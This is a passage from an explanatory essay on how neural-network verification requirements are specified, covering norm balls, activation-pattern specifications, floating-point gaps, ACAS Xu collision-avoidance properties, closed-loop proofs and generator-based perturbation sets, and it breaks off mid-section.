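Corruption tests alter existing images. Taking images from a different source is a bigger change. The traffic-sign benchmark in the 2025 verification competition used networks trained on German signs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, one of these networks correctly classified 96.45% of German signs, 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs, counting only the sign types that the datasets share. The benchmark's specifications are L∞ balls around three German test images for each network, so proving all of them would show nothing about accuracy on Belgian or Chinese signs.

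Robust training may not help with such changes, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that for many changes of dataset, a network's accuracy on the new data rises with its accuracy on the old. Changing the architecture did little to narrow the gap between the two, but better pretraining data sometimes narrowed it. If the same relation holds for robust networks, their lower accuracy on ordinary images will also mean lower accuracy on new datasets. A review, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), cites evidence that adversarial training can make networks perform worse on certain new datasets.

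The effect also depends on what changes between training and use. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) considers models trained on data in which an irrelevant feature matches the label 95% of the time, then tested on data in which it does not. Earlier work had described a trade-off in this setting, where models that were more robust to attacks were less robust to the change in data. The 2026 paper finds that this trade-off does not always hold, and that adversarial perturbations improve accuracy on the new data under some conditions.

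### Certificates around training examples

Geng and colleagues object that local robustness makes the data the specification, because it defines correct behaviour only in small neighbourhoods of labelled examples. A new image that falls outside every certified ball gets no guarantee, even if it comes from the same country as those examples and from a working scanner.

On MNIST, no test image fell inside a verified ball around a training image. The largest L∞ radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit were much further apart than that. Two people's handwritten 1s never line up exactly, so at least one pixel is nearly black in one image and nearly white in the other, which alone makes the L∞ distance large. Larger balls would not have solved the problem. For one test image of a 1, Geng and colleagues took the closest training image and found an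 adversarial example within 0.2 of that training image. The test image was much further away, so any ball large enough to include it would also include the adversarial example and fail verification.

The complaint applies only to certificates computed in advance, and a system can verify each image as it arrives, as with the sensor readings discussed earlier. Certified accuracy on a test set also predicts how often certification will succeed on new images from the same source. If a verifier certifies 60% of 10,000 test images, it should certify about 60% of new ones, give or take about one percentage point. Neither reply guarantees the label of a new image, and the prediction fails when the source changes.

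Most combinations of pixels look like static, so covering more of the input space is not a goal in itself. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the inputs a network receives in operation usually make up a small part of all possible inputs. A useful specification has to cover that part, but nobody knows its exact shape.

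### Specifications from neuron activation patterns

Geng and colleagues propose to describe each class by an activation pattern, which lists some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive, and leaves the rest unconstrained. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Images of the same digit can differ greatly in their pixels and still activate many of the same neurons.

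The method finds the pattern for a digit by running all the training images of that digit through the network and counting how often each neuron is active. Neurons that are active for at least a threshold share δ of the images go on the "active" list, and those that are inactive for at least that share go on the "inactive" list. In a small example, one neuron is active for two of the ten points in a class. With δ = 1, the pattern does not constrain that neuron, and all ten points fit. With δ = 0.8, the pattern requires the neuron to be inactive, so the two points no longer fit. Lowering δ therefore adds conditions and shrinks the region.

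The verifier then has to prove that every input that fits the pattern gets the right class. Geng and colleagues used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The pattern fixes the state of every neuron on its lists, so Marabou doesn't need to split on those neurons. This makes the proof easier even though the region may be far larger than a ball.

The choice of δ determines how many images the pattern covers. For the digit 1, with 1,135 test images, the results were as follows.

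| δ | Test images of a 1 that fit the pattern | Images of other digits that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network assigns class 1 to every input that fits the pattern. The paper's headline figure of 84% comes from this result and applies only to the digit 1. The patterns for the other digits matched between 71% and 82% of their test images at the same threshold. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can fit the patterns of two digits at that threshold.

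They also combined patterns with balls, by asking the verifier to check only the part of a ball that fits the pattern. Of seven MNIST examples whose ordinary ball of radius 0.3 contained a counterexample, six passed once the pattern was added. On CIFAR-10, with a looser threshold of 0.9 and a radius of 0.12, three of seven examples passed, but this test ruled out only one wrong class for each image. In all these cases the counterexamples still exist and the new specification excludes them, so the network is no more robust than before. A deployed system would have to check whether each input fits the pattern and treat those that don't as unproven, including 16% of the 1s.

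The main objection is that a specification derived from the network cannot establish what is correct. The proof shows that inputs which activate certain neurons get class 1, but not that they are pictures of a 1. If someone had swapped the labels of all the 1s and 7s before training, the method would find a pattern for "1" that fits pictures of 7s, and the verifier could prove that the network classifies them all as 1s. Retraining the network would also change the specification, even though the task stays the same. The researcher can also adjust δ until the proof succeeds, as happened here between 1.00 and 0.99, whereas a network can fail a requirement that comes from outside it.

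The test results support this on a small scale. At δ = 0.99, 24 test images fit the pattern of a digit other than the one on their label. Geng and colleagues give the example of an image labelled 7 that fits the verified pattern for 1, although their table counts no such image at that threshold. They attribute the problem to the dataset, because some of these images look mislabelled to people too. They may be right, but it takes a person to notice the mislabelling. The patterns do contain some outside information, since human labels determine which images go into each count. The evidence that the patterns match real digits comes from those labels and the test set, not from the proof.

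A later paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. People use machine learning for tasks they cannot define exactly, yet verification needs an exact definition. The paper proposes learning the specification as well, and illustrates this on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, in the region where the advice is a weak left turn in a head-on encounter.

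| Specification | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| One shared pattern from the three points | 10.61% |
| Pattern from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with unnecessary neurons removed | 32.43% |

The basic method removes unnecessary neurons by dropping one condition at a time and keeping the change if the verifier still succeeds. Even the best pattern leaves two-thirds of the region uncovered. It also gives no reason to think that a weak left turn is the right advice there.

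Other methods take the specification from outside the network. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications from data. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) covers networks that help run computer systems, and derives specifications from existing algorithms that do the same job. If the existing algorithm is reliable, a disagreement can reveal a mistake in the network. This works only where such an algorithm exists, and for handwriting recognition nobody has one more trustworthy than the network.

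### The network on paper and the network that runs

All of these proofs also assume that the computer calculates the network's output exactly. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the output can depend on the order of the operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and −1,000 in that order. The first sum, 1,004, rounds to 1,000, so the total is 0. If the computer adds 1,000 and −1,000 first, the total is 4.

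A network's layers mostly compute long sums. Graphics processors split these sums into parts and add them in parallel, in an order that can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order may even change between runs on the same system, and that keeping it fixed slows computation and takes engineering effort.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a verifier that is sound for the real-number network can be unsound for the deployed one. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but that only ensures that their bounds contain the exact real-number output. The deployed program may add the same numbers in a different order and produce a result outside those bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the implementation gap.

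Szász and colleagues built MNIST networks that behave differently depending on where they run, to show that the gap can be large. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one setting and 0.11% in another. They tested eight verifiers, some in more than one configuration, and none detected all the hidden behaviour. Because the networks were designed to be malicious, the results show what an attacker who supplies the network could do, but they don't measure how often ordinary networks fail.

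Smaller differences turned up without any attacker in the 2025 verification competition. Some counterexamples broke the specification on the machine that found them but not on the organizers' machine. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by no more than 0.000001. Two verifiers swapped places between the two rankings. Among the tools that aim for sound proofs, 51 results counted as correct proofs under the strict rule but as errors under the looser one. Some of those proofs may well be right for the real-number network, but with a margin smaller than the numerical differences between machines.

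For ordinary networks, a safety margin can deal with much of this. In the two-input example from the first section, interval arithmetic proved that the correct class leads by at least 0.2 throughout the ball. If rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, the lead in the deployed program is at least 0.198, and the certificate still holds. The engineer needs a reliable limit on the rounding error, which depends on the weights, the precision and every possible order of addition. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal places, makes this limit easier to find.

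Another approach is to verify the program that will run. Szász and colleagues showed that interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed network if the program always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also address the floating-point computation directly. Such a proof applies to one combination of hardware and software, so the engineer has to know what the network will run on before starting the proof and may have to repeat it after an update.

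## What does a requirement drawn from the operating environment look like?

A requirement drawn from the operating environment describes a situation that may arise in use and the outputs acceptable there. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first built it as a table that scores each possible manoeuvre for each combination of sensor measurements. The table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to test ten properties of these prototype networks.

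Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft it steers (the ownship) and a nearby aircraft (the intruder):

- ρ, the distance between them, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, in radians anticlockwise from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v, the ownship's speed, in feet per second
- w, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

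The network gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The lowest score determines the advisory, unlike in the classifiers described so far.

The right advisory also depends on the previous advisory and on τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ from 0 to 100.

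### Three of the ten properties

Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship:

If ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v ≥ 1,145 and w ≤ 60, then the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500.

The intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and flies at no more than 66 km/h, while the ownship flies at 1,256 km/h or more. The angles can take any value. Even if the aircraft flew straight at each other, they would need about 44 seconds to meet, so "clear of conflict" should not score very badly. The property reflects a concern of alerting-system designers, who try to prevent collisions without issuing needless alerts. Somebody probably chose the exact speeds more for convenience than from aviation knowledge, since they mark the top 5% of the ownship's speed range and the bottom 5% of the intruder's.

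Property 3 concerns a fast intruder straight ahead and coming towards the ownship:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Any pilot knows that this situation calls for a turn, but it takes expert knowledge to identify the exception. Katz and colleagues left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and τ is 60 seconds or more, presumably because an aircraft doesn't need to turn to avoid an intruder well above or below it. Later work, including VNN-COMP, applied the property to all 45 networks. In the 2025 VNN-COMP results, the only counterexamples to property 3 appear to come from those three networks.

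Property 8 applies to the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 100 seconds:

If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v ≤ 1,200 and 600 ≤ w ≤ 1,200, then either weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest score.

Here the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction, long before the two would lose vertical separation. The ownship should either continue its gentle left turn or stop turning. People with access to the original table could check what it advised here. Reluplex found a counterexample on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

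Members of the team had this knowledge themselves. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer helped write the 2016 paper on compressing the table into a network, and Kochenderfer had worked on the collision-avoidance system for years. The team also thanked Neal Suchy of the US Federal Aviation Administration for comments and support.

Even so, one of the ten requirements, property 2, turned out to be too strict. It covers the same encounters as property 1 and forbids the network from giving "clear of conflict" the worst score. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Property 2 is still in the competition, so a verifier can correctly report a counterexample that may not be a fault in the network.

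### The same network with a norm ball

Katz and colleagues ran the local robustness tests described in the first section on one of these networks. The table compares property 3 with a ball of radius δ.

| | Property 3 | Norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | Within δ of the reference point |
| Direction of intruder | Within 0.06 radians of straight ahead | Within δ of the reference point |
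| Intruder's heading | Almost opposite to the ownship's | Within δ of the reference point |
| Speeds | At least 980 and 960 feet per second | Within δ of the reference point |
| Required output | Any turn | The network's own advisory at the reference point |
| Meaning of a counterexample | The network advises no turn with an aircraft dead ahead | The advisory changes somewhere in the ball |

A single δ for feet, radians and speeds makes sense only after scaling. If engineers divide each input by its full range, a δ of 0.05 allows changes of about 3,000 feet in distance, 18 degrees in each angle and 55 to 60 feet per second in the speeds. A ball around a head-on encounter then includes intruders up to 18 degrees to either side. The network may be right to turn one way for some of them and the other way for the rest, but this violates the robustness property. Either turn satisfies property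 3. If the network wrongly advises "clear of conflict" at the reference point, property 3 fails, but the robustness property can still hold throughout the ball.

Requirements drawn from the environment do not always cover more inputs than a norm ball. With the same scaling, a ball of radius 0.05 fills up to one part in 100,000 of the input space. Property 1 covers about one part in 5,000, but property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. The advantage of these requirements is that somebody chose the region and the acceptable outputs for a reason.

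Four of the ten properties require a single advisory throughout some region, but outside those regions none of the ten prevents the advisory from changing when a sensor reading shifts slightly. A norm ball sized to the sensors' accuracy would still be useful here, to test for such changes.

### How quickly verifiers settle these properties

In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network. VNN-COMP now tests properties 1 to 4 on every network and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances, and allows 116 seconds for each instance. According to Kaulen and colleagues, three verifiers solved all 186 in 2025, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of them, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor and usually took 1 to 3 seconds per instance.

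The faster tools also settled property 7, which forbids strong turns whenever τ is 100 seconds, for every distance, angle and speed in the network's range. Reluplex had timed out on this property, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in about 6 seconds, most of which was start-up time.

### Why good advice at one moment does not prevent a collision

Property 3 holds on all 42 networks it applies to, but it applies too late to help. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) counts any horizontal distance below 500 feet as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft have also lost vertical separation. So if the two aircraft in property 3 are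 at the same height, no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left at a distance of 250 to 400 feet, which is already below the 500-foot threshold.

These properties can reveal a faulty network, but satisfying all ten doesn't establish that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran give two reasons. The outcome depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn command, which the properties leave out. The network also runs again every second and may change its advice, so an acceptable advisory could begin a sequence that ends in a collision.

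### Closed-loop verification

Closed-loop verification proves a property of the network together with the aircraft it steers, over a period of time. It starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of heights and a speed, and repeats three steps:

1. Bound the network's output over the whole set, using the same kinds of bounds as for a norm ball. If one advisory wins throughout, it applies to the whole set. Otherwise, split the set or follow each possible advisory separately.
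2. Push the set through the equations of motion to get a new set that contains every state the aircraft could be in when the network next runs.
3. Check whether the new set contains any forbidden state. If it doesn't, start again from the new set.

An annual friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, tests tools that do this. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a benchmark called VerticalCAS, in which nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. Let h be the intruder's height relative to the ownship, c the ownship's climb rate and a the pilot's upward acceleration. After one second, the new values are

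h′ = h − c − a/2 and c′ = c + a.

At the start, the intruder is between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The height difference must be more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds, for every acceleration the advisory allows the pilot to choose.

Suppose that the ownship is descending at 22.5 feet per second and the network advises a climb at each of the first three steps. The benchmark then lets the pilot accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared (a quarter, seven twenty-fourths or a third of gravity). The equations give these height differences, in feet:

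| Time | Middle acceleration | Gentlest acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 129 to 133 | 129 to 133 |
| 1 second | 111.2 to 115.2 | 110.5 to 114.5 |
| 2 seconds | 102.8 to 106.8 | 100.1 to 104.1 |
| 3 seconds | 103.8 to 107.8 | 97.7 to 101.7 |

With the middle acceleration, the ownship stops descending in time. With the gentlest, it can come within 97.7 feet of the intruder's height, which violates the requirement. The competition results follow the same pattern:

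| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot always chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same eight verdicts, each in less than 0.4 seconds. A third tool, JuliaReach, covered only the middle acceleration and gave the same verdicts there.

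The proofs cover less than the requirement. With three choices of acceleration every second, a pilot could follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences over ten seconds, but the tools checked only one rule for choosing at a time. Even always choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest may not be the worst case, because another choice might change the network's later advice. The violations still show that the requirement fails, because each comes from a sequence that the pilot is allowed to follow.

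The requirement is also only loosely related to collisions. It limits only the height difference between the aircraft, which start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally. A violation after three seconds therefore happens 22 seconds before they could collide, and a proof covering ten seconds stops 15 seconds before they meet. The benchmark's description also gives climb rates of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and presumably should be feet per minute. A verifier can't detect a wrong unit, because the proof can still be mathematically valid.

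### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop by working backwards from collisions. They added a step that rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network runs. After rounding, any region of states gives the network finitely many inputs, so the verifier can run the network on each of them.

The method divides all the near-collision states into small cells. For each cell, it computes the states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier, and keeps those in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the cell. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate. If no cell leads back to such a state, the rounded system is safe.

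When the proof failed, Bak and Tran made the grid finer. They eventually found encounters in which the original, unrounded networks also let the aircraft collide. They could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the ownship's speed.

Their model made the networks' task easier by assuming perfect sensors, a pilot or autopilot that obeys immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision under these conditions is strong evidence against the prototype, since real intruders sometimes fly straight. A safety proof would be weaker evidence in its favour, since it would not cover late turns or an intruder that manoeuvres.

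### Proofs without a time limit

A proof for ten seconds leaves the eleventh open. A safety certificate for a control system removes the time limit by identifying a set of states with two properties: every state in the set is safe, and the system never leaves the set once inside. (This is different from a robustness certificate for one input.)

For example, suppose a machine must keep its position x between −1 and 1, and at each step its controller moves it to 0.5x plus a disturbance of at most 0.2 in either direction. If x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the next position lies between −0.45 and 0.45. That range is within the starting range, so the same argument applies at every later step, and checking one step is enough to prove that x always stays between −1 and 1.

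VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this kind, cersyve, whose tasks each have two to six state variables. Its designers combined the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network so that ordinary verifiers could check it. The proof must cover every state within fixed limits, whereas most other benchmarks cover only small regions or part of the state space. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances in 2025, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

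Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that must keep falling until the system settles. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 instances and found counterexamples for the other 12. However, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network.

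### System, environment and property

Formal verification has a general form that covers all these cases. The verifier receives a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property φ, and tries to prove that S running in E satisfies φ:

S ∥ E ⊨ φ.

| Specification | S | E | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | The network | The input lies within ε of x | The class stays the same |
| ACAS Xu property 3 | One network | A fast intruder is close ahead | The network advises a turn |
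| VerticalCAS | Nine networks | Two aircraft move and a pilot chooses accelerations | Heights differ by more than 100 feet for ten seconds |

A plain norm-ball property puts almost nothing in E, with no sensor, no movement and nobody who responds to the output. A ball based on a sensor's guaranteed accuracy adds one fact about the environment to E, but still leaves out what happens after the network gives its answer. ACAS Xu property 3 also describes only a single moment, though choosing that moment and the acceptable advice took knowledge of flight.

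### Physical limits on a power grid

The ml4acopf benchmark applies the same idea to electricity. Grid operators regularly have to solve a problem called AC optimal power flow, which means finding generator settings that meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading the grid. A network can predict the solution much faster than a conventional solver can compute it, but the prediction may break physical laws or damage equipment. The specifications limit four kinds of violation:

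- At each connection point, the power coming in must equal the power going out.
- The power flow on each line must stay within the line's thermal limits.
- Each generator must stay within its minimum and maximum output.
- Each voltage must stay within its limits.

Exact agreement is hard for a network to achieve, so the verifier checks that the worst violation stays below a tolerance. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the 69 instances, found counterexamples for five and could not decide six.

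Local robustness would be the wrong requirement for this network. If demand rises by 50 megawatts, the generators have to produce at least 50 megawatts more, so a network whose output barely changed would leave customers short of power. The physical limits let the output change as long as the grid can handle it.

The benchmark takes its property φ from physics, but its environment E captures little of a real grid's operating conditions, because its designers chose the range of demand to make the problems suitably hard rather than to match a real grid.

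### What these requirements cost

The methods work best with few inputs. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. With ten grid values per input, Bak and Tran's method would have 100,000 combinations for five inputs and 10³⁰⁷² for 3,072. The controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 have at most 12 inputs and about a thousand neurons, much smaller than many networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

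Repeated steps make the problem harder because the error in each bound carries over into the next step. CORA's bounds for a 40-second spacecraft docking grew until they were useless, although its simulations looked stable. No tool solved that benchmark in 2026.

Robust training can reduce this difficulty. Sasaki and colleagues compared two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, one with ordinary training and one trained on whole sets of nearby states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. So the idea behind norm-ball training can help even when the final requirement concerns the robot's path.

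Engineers also need to know the equations involved. They can write down how an aircraft turns or a pendulum swings, but they have no comparable equation for the image a camera will produce at a given position. How much of the wider world can be modeled this way is disputed.

Writing such a requirement takes experts time even when the equations are known, because they have to choose the dangerous situations, decide which outputs are acceptable and notice exceptions such as an intruder far above. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues add in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that each component of a system may need a different verification method, so verifying the whole system takes a lot of work.

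Finally, the guarantee holds only for the equations used in the proof, and a small change to them can reverse the result. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a network has to bring a pendulum within a certain range of angles after half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, can only model continuous updates, and it found that the same network fails with them. An engineer who relies on the proof therefore has to make sure the real controller updates every 0.05 seconds.

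## Can a learned or simulated model of realistic changes replace the ball?

The requirements for aircraft and power grids rely on inputs with a physical meaning, such as distance or electrical load. With a camera image, the inputs are pixels, and nobody can write "a pedestrian is present" as constraints on them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method mathematically describes the range of images a system might encounter.

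The main alternative to the norm ball is to put a second model, G, in front of the network f. G takes a few numbers z, such as a camera's position or an amount of fog, and produces an image, which f processes. The verifier treats the pair as one network and tries to prove that f(G(z)) is acceptable for every z in a chosen region.

For the earlier 28-by-28 image with a black left half and a white right half, G can have one input s, the distance the edge moves left, from 0 to 1 column. The 28 pixels just left of the edge take the brightness s, and the rest stay the same. An L∞ ball large enough to include the full shift contains every possible image, while G produces only those with the edge somewhere in that range. The verifier also has to handle only one input instead of 784.

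### Moving a camera through a scanned room

The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP uses images computed from dense 3D scans of indoor scenes, stored as clouds of coloured points. From these scans, a program can compute the picture a camera would take from any position. Each network sorts the pictures into 20 classes, and its output should stay the same while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another.

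The verified movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees. If a picture 56 pixels wide shows a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about one degree, so the turn shifts the picture by about a four-thousandth of a pixel. A proof for a hundredth of a millimetre in each direction covers 0.02 millimetres of travel, so covering one centimetre of a robot's movement would take 500 such proofs end to end.

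The competition version also loses the advantage of having few inputs. The designers computed the pictures in advance and recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 5,376 numbers in the image. The verifier has to check the whole box of images between these limits. In the moving-edge example, such a box would let each of the 28 pixels vary separately, so it would include jagged edges that no movement produces. Larger movements add many more of these impossible images, which is probably one reason the movements are so small.

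In 2026, three verifiers each proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for six. A proof for the box also covers the camera pictures inside it, but a counterexample is harder to interpret because it may be a picture the camera could never take.

MetaRoom models the environment using scans of particular rooms and the physics of how a camera forms an image. The designers chose which movements to allow. The proofs do not cover a change of lighting or a moved chair, and a new room needs a new scan.

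### Learning changes from pairs of images

Changes in fog and lighting are harder to compute from geometry. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) instead train a generator on pairs of original and changed images, using a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder takes both images and compresses the change into a short list of numbers, called a latent code. Its generator, g, takes the original image and the code and is trained to reproduce the changed image. Training also pushes the codes towards a normal distribution, so codes near the centre should stand for typical changes.

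After training, the perturbation set for an image x is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This is still a norm ball, but it contains codes instead of images. A small change in a code can alter every pixel of the image in a coordinated way, as fog does.

The data also help to set the radius. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used twelve blur, weather and digital corruptions at the highest severity. They chose radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the norms of the corrupted images' codes. The table compares four kinds of training.

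| Training | Original images | Corrupted images | Under attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, L∞ ball on pixels | 89.7% | 71.2% | 23.6% |
| Corrupted images added | 90.6% | 87.7% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 55.6% |

Training on the learned set reduced accuracy on original images only slightly. It also raised accuracy on three corruptions absent from training to 89.9%, from 68.1% with ordinary training. The last column favours this method because the attacks search the same learned set it was trained on. Attacks can also miss the worst inputs, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than that column shows.

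In a harder test, networks had to label the materials in photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each shown under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training directly on the photographs, adversarial training on the learned set raised accuracy under the strongest attacks from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy on the photographs themselves from 45.2% to 41.7%.

### Proofs over learned changes

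Wong and Kolter obtained certificates by applying randomized smoothing to the code, so their guarantees are probabilistic. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of generator but proved the property for every code in the ball.

The generator's last layer made this difficult because it uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Unlike a ReLU, the sigmoid has no linear pieces for a verifier to split on. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run the verifier. If it reports a counterexample, they check whether the point lies on the true curves. If the point does not, they add a bound made of two line segments that excludes it and run the verifier again. This refines the bounds only where necessary for a proof, which matters because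 a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 sigmoids.

They tested ordinary classifiers on 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many images were certified at each radius δ in the code.

| Dataset and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
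| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii are small compared with the changes the generator was trained to make. Each entry of the code is measured in standard deviations, and only 38% of values from a normal distribution lie within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean. The VNN-COMP version of the shear problem has 792 inputs for a 784-pixel image, which suggests a code of eight numbers. If so, a ball of radius 0.5 contains at most 0.05% (0.38⁸) of codes. The share of images covered could be higher, because different codes may produce nearly the same image.

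Proofs succeeded more often when the network had been trained on the kind of change being verified. On sheared digits at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% of images for an ordinary network, 73.8% for one trained against pixel attacks, and 86.6% for one trained on generated shears.

Verifiers have since become much better at these problems. In 2026, six of them settled all 72 instances of the shear benchmark, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic verifier, settled 61.

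The environmental knowledge in these sets comes from paired data, and an expert decides which changes to collect. In the data used by Wu and colleagues, a program created the fog, blur and shear. Wong and Kolter's lighting photographs are closer to real conditions, but they required 25 photographs of every scene. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such data may be expensive to collect, but think safety-critical uses could justify the cost.

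### Steering an aircraft by camera

A generator can also produce a whole scene. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its right wing. (Sydney Katz led this study, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

The controller receives a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. From this, it estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

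φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The team trained the generator on 10,000 images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, taken along 200 metres of one runway at Grant County International Airport. The images covered positions up to 11 metres either side of the centre line and heading errors of up to 30 degrees. The generator takes the position p, the heading error θ and two latent variables, which represent differences between images taken from the same position and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

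The generator came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from the training images. Its convolutional design did not suit most verifiers, so the team trained a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. Joining this network to the controller reduced the verifier's problem from 128 pixels to four inputs.

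The closed-loop verification divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles over all values of the latent variables. Equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could reach next.

Suppose the aircraft is 4 metres from the centre line and points straight ahead. If the network estimates both correctly, φ is −2.96 (presumably in degrees), which turns the aircraft by about 3 degrees per second at its speed of 5 metres per second. If the estimate of p can range from 3 to 5 metres across the generated images, the turn can range from 2.2 to 3.7 degrees per second, and the proof has to cover that whole range.

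Katz and colleagues proved two results for the images in their model:

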